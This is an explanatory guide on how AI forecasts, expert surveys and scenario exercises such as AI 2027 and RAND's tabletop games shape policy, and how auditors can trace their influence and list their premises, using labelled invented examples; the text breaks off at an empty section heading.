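# How AI forecasts and scenario exercises shape policy priorities, and how to audit their premises

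## What AI forecasts and scenario exercises are, and what an audit examines

Research institutes, forecasting websites and governments produce AI forecasts and scenario exercises to try to work out how artificial intelligence may develop and affect society, early enough for people to prepare. A forecast states how likely a defined event is, or when to expect it, in a form that people can later check. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, normally without a probability, that planners use to test their plans. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator gives players roles and a scenario, and the players decide how to respond.

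Officials draw on all of these when they choose which AI risks and opportunities to prepare for. For each one, someone has to define the event, pick the participants, supply the data and decide how to combine many answers into one. A premise is any such choice that the result depends on, and the same method can give a quite different answer with different premises. An auditor starts from a policy, traces it back through the forecast or exercise to the premises, and checks whether each step holds.

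A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can depend heavily on how the term is defined. AGI usually means AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive or economically valuable work. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The predictions are compatible because AGI could exist for years before it had a major effect on labour.

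### Five kinds of product

In an expert survey, specialists answer a questionnaire, and the organisers usually reduce the spread of answers to one probability or one date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round of a survey that the group has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results appeared in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

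The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing panel of specialists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Keeping a standing panel makes trends easier to interpret. AI Impacts draws a new sample of recent authors for each round of its survey, so a shift between rounds can come from new respondents as well as from people changing their minds.

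Crowd forecasts combine predictions from anyone who wants to take part into a community forecast that changes as people update. They need a precisely worded question and rules for deciding when the event has happened. Metaculus is the best-known platform for questions about AGI. Its rules must be concrete enough to settle the question, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because a narrower target is easier to reach.

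A quantitative model calculates dates or probabilities from measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used for training, and estimated parameters, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes one such model. The parameters that matter most are often judgements, as in a survey of experts, although the model's output can look more objective. Sarma and colleagues note that uncertain guesses about the automation of research dominate the output of one influential model of how fast AI progress could accelerate.

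Scenario writers start with a set of uncertain factors, judge which combinations are consistent, and turn them into one or more narratives. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, written for policymakers across the UK government. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single detailed path from the AI systems of that time through the automation of AI research. Because the same group also publishes a forecasting model, readers can easily mistake the dates in the story for the model's output.

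In a tabletop exercise, the organisers give participants a crisis, roles and a facilitator, then write up the arguments and recommendations that result. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player hours over about a year, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

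*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario exercise in which players first learn that China's Communist Party will spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought remained, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. The runs are evidence of how people like these players might reason in a crisis, but not of how likely China is to launch such a programme, because the organisers wrote it into the scenario.

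### The vocabulary of the numbers

A forecaster who gives an event a 20 percent probability expects it to happen in about one of every five similar cases. An unprecedented event has no similar cases to count, so the probability is the forecaster's degree of belief. Most of the probabilities cited about advanced AI are of this kind.

Suppose five people forecast the year in which an AI system will first pass some stated test, and answer 2028, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2060. The median is the middle answer, 2031. The mean is about 2037, because the one late answer raises it. Forecasters give intervals to show how unsure they are, which the median and mean don't capture. If a forecaster's 80 percent interval runs from 2028 to 2045, they think there is an 80 percent chance that the date falls between those years, and they normally split the remaining 20 percent evenly between earlier and later dates.

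"Median" is also used when a forecaster spreads probability over many years, and there it means the year by which the total reaches 50 percent. The AI Impacts surveys' headline dates for HLMI, 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the latest, are medians of this kind. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and took the year at which the average reached 50 percent. The 2023 average gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, with the other 50 percent on later years or on its never happening. The 2047 date therefore does not mean that most researchers expected HLMI in that year.

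A conditional forecast applies only if some stated event or policy occurs. The HLMI question was conditional, since Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The resulting dates do not apply if, say, a war halts research. Conditions can also make a forecast more useful. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release, describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of risk under two conditions. With no further intervention, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths. With cost-effective mitigation, only five stayed above 10 percent. Anyone who quotes the figure of 18 without its condition omits the information most relevant to policy.

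Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20 percent chance, about ten should happen. If 25 happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since events given a 10 percent chance should sometimes happen. Nobody has a calibration record on AGI, which has not arrived under any definition that forecasters agree on.

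AI forecasts often cite a model's time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled humans need for a set of tasks, mostly in software. The horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours, its 50 percent horizon is two hours, even if the model itself finishes in five minutes. The Government Office for Science cites a horizon of about 12 hours as of February 2026, and cautions that the measure is specific to its tasks and does not imply the same autonomy in real work. An employer who needs 99 percent reliability would have to look at much shorter tasks, because a model fails half the time at its 50 percent horizon.

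### What planners get from a scenario without a probability

The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its five scenarios are. Officials can still use them to check whether a plan would fail in a given future, because that doesn't require knowing the odds of that future. For example, a retraining programme with places for 50,000 people a year may cope well if AI progress slows, but be far too small if AI pushes people out of most tasks. The department might then write down in advance how it would expand the programme, which takes little work. Military planners have long worked this way. Sarma and colleagues observe that they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommend treating AGI similarly.

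Planning for scenarios without estimating their likelihood works best when preparation is cheap. When a remedy is expensive or crowds out others, the decision to adopt it depends on some judgment of likelihood, even if no one writes that judgment down. The choice of scenarios also shapes what officials worry about before they weigh any probabilities, because only the scenarios someone has written get discussed in workshops.

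Forecasts and scenario exercises are meant to influence governance priorities, a term that covers commitments of very different weight. A forecast that easily justifies an agenda item may be far too weak to justify a law. The lightest commitment is a place on an agenda, such as a standing item at a meeting of ministers. A budget takes money from something else. A legal duty binds people outside government, and governments hesitate to impose one. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report from the Washington State broadcaster TVW, describes how President Trump preferred a voluntary scheme for screening the most capable models before release to a mandate for the whole industry. A contingency plan incurs most of its cost only if the event happens. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of a RAND exercise on a biological threat, proposes playbooks of this sort,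 along with new capabilities such as better biological surveillance, which would need a budget from the start.

### The chain from premises to policy

An auditor can trace the path from premise to policy through five stages. The first is the premises themselves. The second is the procedure applied to them, which may involve collecting and combining answers, running a model or playing out a crisis. The third is the result the producers record, such as a figure, a narrative or a list of recommendations. The fourth is the published headline, a short version that reaches people who will never open the document. The fifth is the policy conclusion, the claim that somebody should act on the result.

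An invented case shows why each link needs its own check. A health ministry is deciding whether to pay for drills that would teach emergency departments to work without computers. It asks nine security specialists how likely it is that, before the end of 2028, an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut at least one of the country's 60 emergency departments for a day or more. They answer 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 40 and 60 percent, and the ministry uses the median, 10 percent. A shutdown would cost 30 million euros, and the drills would halve that loss, saving 15 million. The expected saving is therefore 0.10 × 15 million, or 1.5 million euros. This assumes that a second shutdown is too unlikely to matter. The drills cost 2 million, so on these figures the ministry should not buy them.

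Now let one thing go wrong at a time, with every other step done properly.

| Link with the error | What goes wrong | What the ministry believes | Expected saving (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10 percent chance | 1.5 |
| Premises | The briefing for the specialists wrongly counts failures of booking systems as past shutdowns, and their median answer rises | 20 percent chance | 3.0 |
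| Procedure | The web form discards one-digit answers, so the four lowest vanish | 15 percent chance | 2.25 |
| Result | An analyst copies in the answer to the next question, about cyberattacks of every kind | 30 percent chance | 4.5 |
| Published headline | The press office writes that one in ten emergency departments will shut | Six shutdowns | 90 |
| Policy conclusion | The budget team assumes that the drills prevent the whole loss | 10 percent chance | 3.0 |

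Any one of these errors is enough to make the ministry buy the drills. An auditor who only compared the press release with the report would catch one of the five. The faulty briefing is probably the hardest to find, because all the later documents agree with one another. Had the drills cost 1 million euros, the ministry would have bought them even on the sound figure, so none of the errors would have changed the decision. It therefore helps to work out early the figure at which the decision would change (at the actual price, a little over 13 percent), before spending weeks on a flaw that could not have moved the forecast that far.

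Errors at the headline link are fairly common. TVW quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, as saying that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was about a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". The number is correct, but Portfolio stresses that the question also covered permanent and severe loss of human power short of extinction. The retelling therefore attaches the figure to a narrower event than the one respondents judged.

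Specialists make the same mistake. In their chapter on methods, Sarma and colleagues cite the AI Impacts survey but define HLMI using the wording of an older survey by other researchers, in which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That is much easier to achieve than the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Language models drafted most of the review, and each co-author then went through every reference. Checking that a source exists and contains the cited number won't catch this kind of error, because the number is real but paired with the wrong definition.

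## How to trace a forecast's influence on policy

An audit often begins because someone believes that a forecast or exercise caused a policy. The auditor should check this early, because if officials would have made the same decision anyway, even a serious flaw in the forecast's premises doesn't explain the decision. The auditor should then look for what does.

Here, a forecast influences a decision if officials would have decided differently, or at a different time, had they never come across it. Nobody can rerun the decision to check, so an auditor has to rely on four kinds of evidence: exposure, citation, change and attribution. These run roughly from weakest to strongest, though a decision can leave a stronger kind without a weaker one. Suppose the health ministry in the earlier example buys its drills for emergency departments.

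| Rung | What the auditor finds | What this fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The minister's adviser attended a briefing on the specialists' estimate | That the adviser believed the estimate or passed it on |
| Citation | The ministry's budget paper cites the estimate | That the estimate came before the decision, since officials may have added it later as support |
| Change | The drills have 2 million euros in this year's budget and had nothing last year | That the estimate caused the change, since a new minister or a cyberattack in the news could have done so |
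| Attribution | The minister says in the minutes that the estimate settled the matter | That the minister would have refused without it, since people misremember their reasons and prefer respectable ones |

A policy change that follows a forecast is weaker evidence of the forecast's influence than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 forecasts about AI and cybersecurity influenced a budget. A visible change follows 12 of those 20, but also 32 of the other 80, because ministries are spending more on cybersecurity anyway. The forecast therefore mattered in only 12 of the 44 cases where an auditor sees a change, or 27 percent. Now suppose that ministers credit the forecast on the record in six of the 20 cases where it mattered, and in two of the other 80, where they wanted support for a choice they had already made. The forecast then mattered in six of the eight cases where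 ministers credited it, or 75 percent. Auditors can substitute their own estimates to see how much a piece of evidence should change their view.

The easiest test is to compare dates, because a forecast cannot have influenced a decision that officials had already made. Drafts are more informative, if the auditor can get them. If a budget paper included no drills before officials were briefed on the forecast but included them afterward, that narrows the possible causes considerably. Distinctive material also helps, such as an unusual number, category or mistake that appears in both the policy document and the forecast but nowhere else. General advice, such as investing in cybersecurity, is weaker evidence because it could have come from many sources.

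### The 2022 Situation Room exercise and the chip controls

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, started an interagency planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. He described it in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do in an AI race, partly by role-playing the two sides. The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Director of National Intelligence all sent representatives.

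In October 2022 the administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. A connection seems plausible because the exercise and the controls dealt with the same rivalry in the same year, and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, took part in the exercise.

On the ladder, this counts as exposure and a change. Even the order of events is unclear, because Sullivan's public accounts date the exercise only to 2022. The details and results remain classified, and he would not tell TIME how the exercise ended. Nobody outside government can therefore show that the exercise led to the controls.

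Sullivan's later remarks count somewhat against the simple story. In January 2026 he spoke to The Verge for *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, after President Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to China. The interviewer asked whether the exercise had ever included a scenario in which the private sector's interests prevailed over the government's. Sullivan replied that "we did not factor in the possibility" of the United States rolling back its own export controls. The scenarios assumed the policy would continue, which he conceded was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

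So the controls were a premise of at least some of the scenarios, and players who take a policy for granted are poorly placed to discover the case for adopting it. But this doesn't rule out influence, because the process involved several meetings and early ones could have come before October. Sullivan may also have had in mind the older restrictions from Trump's first term, which he told The Verge the Biden administration had built on and expanded.

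The controls also have possible explanations that don't involve the exercise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Citing WIRED, Transformer also traces the key work on the controls to a handful of people whose careers had overlapped at a Washington research centre and in the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the commission. So the idea and some of the people who would carry it out were in place the year before.

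An exercise and a policy may also have a common cause. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI. With three days left in office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether China or America prevailed in an AI arms race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Axios reporters' recollection that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Officials worried about China might well hold an exercise about an AI race and also restrict chip sales, without either decision causing the other.

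Comparing the dates of the sessions with dated drafts of the export rule would help to separate these explanations. A decision memorandum that cited the exercise would help more. Public speeches are weaker evidence, because an official could learn the same things from a scenario exercise or a newspaper. For example, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) stressed how fast AI was advancing and gave Google DeepMind's predictions of protein structures as an example.

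### AI 2027 and its readers in government

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier podcast guests. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

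This is unusually good evidence of exposure, since auditors can rarely show that a senior official has read a particular document, but it is poor evidence of anything more. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months later, did not mention AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman systems, as TIME points out. The central event of *AI 2027* is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, said that most people in the administration thought such an explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer.

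Two features of the plan might suggest that *AI 2027* influenced it, but neither is strong evidence. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI, and *AI 2027* also describes a race with China. But Vance had already said in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The plan also urges agencies to make AI systems easier to interpret and control, which readers of the scenario would welcome. Researchers had been asking for that for years, so this recommendation isn't distinctive enough to trace to any one source.

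Comparing dates can also rule out influence that a reader might otherwise infer. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host describes Sullivan as taking scenarios like *AI 2027* seriously. But Sullivan left office in January 2025, before *AI 2027* was published, so it could not have shaped what he did as national security adviser.

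*AI 2027* may still have had an effect. A scenario can change what officials consider conceivable, or what journalists ask them, without changing the next plan. An auditor who wants to claim that kind of influence should name a specific effect, such as a place on an agenda, and look for evidence of it. Vance's remark alone isn't enough evidence, because Douthat raised the subject.

### Use by departments, officials and legislators

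Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the Government Office for Science's scenarios that officials across government have used them to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI. Her statement covers the earlier set, which the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025, so it is not evidence that officials have used the new set from June 2026.

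Stress-testing a policy against a scenario goes further than reading the scenario, because someone has to compare the two. But the foreword omits which departments did this and what they decided, and the claim comes from the organisation that produced the scenarios. The claim may well be true, and an auditor could check it by asking a department for the policy it tested, the date of the session and any revision that followed.

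A stress test can be useful even if it leads to no revisions, because a department whose plan passes goes ahead with it unchanged. An auditor who finds no revisions can look for a record, made before the session, of what result would have led the department to revise the plan. If no result would have, the session was probably closer to a briefing than a test.

The Government Office for Science hopes all departments will use the new scenarios as a shared baseline, and offers to help them do so. Widespread use would make the scenarios' influence easier to trace, because departments would use the same names and assumptions. But it would also make errors harder to spot, because plans based on the same scenarios may agree, and a reader could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

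Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop on AI scenarios in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by CIGI's Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the event. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They considered futures ranging from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence.

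The recommendations are ambitious. One is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate decision-making process has found the risk tolerable. This can't be read as Canadian policy, or even as the view of the officials in the room, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota caution that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. The workshop was also held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages frankness but makes attribution difficult, since no participant can publicly report that a particular official changed their mind.

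The organisers sent participants a background paper before the March 2025 workshop, and the published scenarios were adapted from it. The report came out in 2026 and cites work from that year, so an auditor who found one of its phrases in a later Canadian strategy could not assume that officials had heard it at the workshop. The auditor would have to compare the strategy with the background paper itself, and check whether the phrase came from the participants' discussion or from the organisers, who had supplied the scenarios.

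There is even less evidence that the July 2026 exercise for US legislators affected policy. David DiMolfetta's Defense One article *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* describes a crisis simulation that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran for members and staff of the House committees on homeland security and on China. In the scenario, China begins a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Suspected Chinese hackers then attack American ports, railways and airports, using AI to interfere with logistics and to spread misinformation. The players had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that own them.

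The organisers gave reporters a summary just before play began and asked them to leave before the discussion. The coverage therefore shows who was there and what the scenario contained, but not what anyone concluded. Before the reporters left, Representative Michael McCaul told the participants that cyber is "always going to be a leader in any kinetic war", a belief he already held when he arrived. He also said that his committee had already received extensive briefings on AI, including on Anthropic's Mythos model. If the committee later writes a bill on AI-enabled cyberattacks, those briefings may be the reason, rather than the exercise.

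The scenario also departed from the official assessment. Defense One reports that US intelligence agencies judged earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. It is reasonable to prepare for an unlikely crisis, but an auditor should check whether anyone later cites the exercise as a reason to expect one. A sensible next step is to list what each participating member had proposed on port and rail security before July, then watch for amendments, hearing questions and funding requests that differ from those proposals.

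### Forecasts that officials ignore, and forecasts they don't cite

Despite these cases, officials are not constantly acting on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues state that decision-makers "have historically underused forecasts", partly because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would alter the outcome. A minister who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would lower it to 10 percent or leave it at 20.

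The best evidence that forecasts are underused comes from outside AI. From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which staff traded on geopolitical events and the prices served as probabilities. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people and was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence products ever cited it.

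The market also had no permanent host agency. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to the research agency that had helped to launch it. The research agency's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not run a mature system, and funding ran out in 2020. A companion programme, which polled forecasters directly and gave more weight to those with good records, was even more accurate than the market. But none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

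The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the two programmes. Sixty percent gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any career reward for using the forecasts. Fifty-six percent pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two people (8 percent) mentioned difficulty of use or lack of transparency. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also inferred the obstacles mainly from a question about how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, rather than why the old ones had failed. And they recruited interviewees largely through contacts in forecasting, who may think better of the forecasts than their colleagues do.

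More recent experience fits the same pattern, though less conclusively. In May 2025, RAND (2025) said its crowd-forecasting programme aimed to become the world's leading enterprise of its kind on policy questions. The programme has since closed, and RAND counts 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions in its archive. The archive gives no reason for the closure, so the closure doesn't prove that officials had no use for the forecasts. Accounts of the programme's impact written while it was running don't prove that officials did find them useful, either. In RAND's 2024 overview, for example, a fellow who studied China's semiconductor industry said that the outputs "will help inform proposed policy actions", which is a hope about future use.

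Forecast producers tend to assume that policymakers will read accurate public forecasts and understand the world better as a result. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* calls this a "supply-side" theory. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) instead proposes fitting forecasting to the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* suggests, among other things, a review process to assess how forecasts influenced decisions. If agencies kept such reviews, much of the tracing described in this section would be unnecessary.

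The argument that policymakers underuse forecasts relies heavily on citations, which is a weakness because a forecast can influence a report that doesn't cite it. An analyst might check a prediction market and then change "likely" to "possible" in a report without mentioning the market. *Powerful Predictions*, a blog post by Forecasting AI Futures on the uses of AI forecasting, argues that every policy recommendation depends on some view of the future, and that policy staff may take that view from forecasts without acknowledging it.

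The blogger found three explicit references in government documents to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They appear in a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a Dutch government vision on generative AI, and a European Commission question-and-answer page about the EU's AI Act. The search, which a language model helped with, was not systematic, so three is a minimum. In its scenarios, the British Government Office for Science also cites Epoch AI and METR for the possibility that AI systems will soon complete tasks that take weeks.

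The European reference is the most interesting, because the law imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Epoch's research may have informed this threshold. But the reference is on a question-and-answer page that explains the rule to the public, and its writers could have looked for supporting research after legislators had settled the number. Negotiating drafts would be much better evidence. Anyone tracing the influence would also have to distinguish Epoch's trend data from its forecasts, since a lawmaker can use a count of existing models without accepting any prediction about future ones.

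How much a missing citation counts against influence depends on how consistently officials cite the forecasts they use. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 forecasts influenced a budget. Suppose officials cite eight of those 20 and four of the other 80. Of the 88 uncited forecasts, 12 were influential, or about 14 percent. Finding no citation should therefore lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that a forecast was influential only slightly, from 20 percent to about 14 percent. The drop would be much larger in a ministry that required staff to cite every forecast they used.

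### When a forecast changes the future it describes

A forecast that influences officials can become more or less likely to come true as a result, an effect called reflexivity. AI forecasts can have this effect because companies and governments react to expectations, and their decisions largely determine how AI develops. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because rain doesn't depend on what people expect.

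Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Before he co-founded Intel, Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Chipmakers invested to keep pace with the trend because they expected competitors to do so, and their investment helped the trend continue.

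A forecast of an AI race between countries could work in a similar way:

1. Forecasters or companies tell US officials that China is racing towards AGI, and that whoever gets there first will gain a lasting advantage.
2. US officials respond by funding American AI and restricting China's access to chips.
3. Chinese officials see the restrictions and the talk of dominance, and conclude that they cannot afford to fall behind.
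4. China puts more money and state direction into AGI than it otherwise would have.
5. The people who made the original forecast point to China's effort as proof that they were right.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, though the early ones have a fair amount of support. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman was warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and saying that his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Defence companies made similar arguments about China, and the Defense Department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase followed the warnings, but it counts only as a change on the ladder, because the department might have asked for more money anyway as the technology improved.

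There is much less evidence of China's reaction. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it describes the relevant mechanism. Transformer also reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, that its latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards it, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. On that account, talk of a race has not yet led China to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold.

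The sources for this argument overlap more than they seem to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the race narrative has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with him. Because both publications rely on his work, they should not count as two independent findings about China.

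China's later actions are also hard to attribute to the forecast. Sullivan told The Verge that China's leaders had declared for many years, long before the export controls, that they meant to end their dependence on American chips. If so, a faster Chinese chip programme would not by itself show that China was reacting to American fears. An auditor would need to find something that changed after the controls or the rhetoric, and that Chinese officials attributed to them.

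A warning can prevent the harm it forecasts. If officials believe specialists' forecast and take precautions that work, the harm doesn't happen and the forecast looks wrong. The British scenarios can be misread this way because the Government Office for Science deliberately leaves out any UK government intervention so that departments can test interventions against the scenarios. If a harm in one of them has not appeared by 2030, the reason might be a policy that the scenario helped to prompt.

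A forecast is harder to score when it prompts people to change the outcome. Suppose an institute gives each of 20 ports a 30 percent chance of a serious cyberattack within two years if nobody improves security, which implies about six attacks. The ports respond by improving security, which cuts the true risk to 10 percent each, and two attacks occur. A scorer who ignores the condition that nobody improves security will conclude that the institute exaggerated the danger threefold. A rival who forecast 10 percent without expecting anyone to act will look well calibrated.

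In a race, a forecast can raise the chance of the event it predicts. For example, a forecaster might give a 30 percent chance that a rival country will launch a state AGI project within four years. Alarmed officials start their own project, which raises the chance of a rival project to 60 percent. If the rival then launches one, the forecaster will seem to have predicted it, even though half of the final probability came from the response to the forecast.

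A producer can make fair scoring easier by writing the forecast in conditional form, with one probability for the case where officials act and another for the case where they don't. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, but their reason is that they are more useful to decision-makers. The scorer can use the probability whose condition held. The other probability can't be scored, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Comparing ports that improved their security with ports that did not may help a little, but the ports that acted were probably the ones most worried about an attack, so the two groups would have faced different risks even before the improvements.

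Forecasters should not be able to excuse every failed warning by claiming that it prevented the harm. Before crediting a warning with prevention, a scorer needs evidence that someone with the power to act knew of the warning, that they took a precaution because of it, and that the precaution was large enough to account for the harm that did not occur. For the ports, this evidence could include dated security budgets, minutes that mention the forecast, and logs of attacks that the new defences stopped. If the ports spent nothing and changed nothing, the two attacks count against the forecast of six.

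## How to list the premises and find where they came from

Once an auditor has good reason to think that a forecast affected a policy, the next step is to list the premises the forecast depends on. Producers rarely supply a complete list. Some premises are in the methods chapter, some are in footnotes, and others are unstated because everyone involved took them for granted. A premises register collects them in a table with one row per premise.

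### The premises register

Each row starts with a claim someone could dispute. "Expert opinion" is too vague, but "the experts' median date moved 13 years earlier in one year" is specific enough. The auditor then records what kind of claim it is, because different kinds fail in different ways. A datum can be false, while a definition can be unsuited to the decision even though it can't be false in the same sense. A judgement is someone's view of something nobody has measured. A rule is a procedure someone chose, such as METR's use of a 50 percent success rate for its time horizon. A value concerns what matters, or how much of one good to give up for another.

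The sample rows below come from the review of AGI forecasting that Sarma and colleagues published at RAND in April 2026.

| Claim | Kind | Who supplied it, and when | Support | What would refute it | How far the result depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 | Datum | AI Impacts, surveys of 2022 and 2023 | Two published surveys with similar questions | An error in the analysis, or proof that only the mix of respondents changed | Heavily, as the main survey evidence for earlier dates |
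| AGI means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level | Definition | The review, 2026, following OpenAI's charter | A stated choice among several definitions | Nothing, but it misleads if the cited forecasts use other definitions | Little for the direction of the shift, heavily for the date |
| Surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models are independent methods | Judgement | The review, 2026 | The methods use different procedures | Shared data, authors or participants | Heavily, for the claim that their agreement is informative |
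| Being unprepared for a dangerous capability costs far more than building test facilities too early | Value, mixed with a judgement about costs | The review, 2026 | An argument without cost figures | Cost estimates that reverse the comparison, though people may still weigh the harms differently | Not at all for the dates, heavily for the advice on security |

The last column has to name a particular result. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 medians for the two definitions are 69 years apart.

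Dates in the register show which rows are out of date. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, the 2023 survey was the most recent large one, and AI Impacts has since published a median of 2042. Giving each premise a single row also exposes inconsistencies. One chapter of the review puts the growth of computing power for training leading models at fourfold to sixfold a year, and an appendix puts it at fourfold to fivefold. The two passages cite different sources, so neither range is necessarily a mistake. But anyone who builds a model on the growth rate has to choose between them, because over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies computing power by about 3,100 and sixfold growth by about 7,800.

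### Four procedures for finding premises

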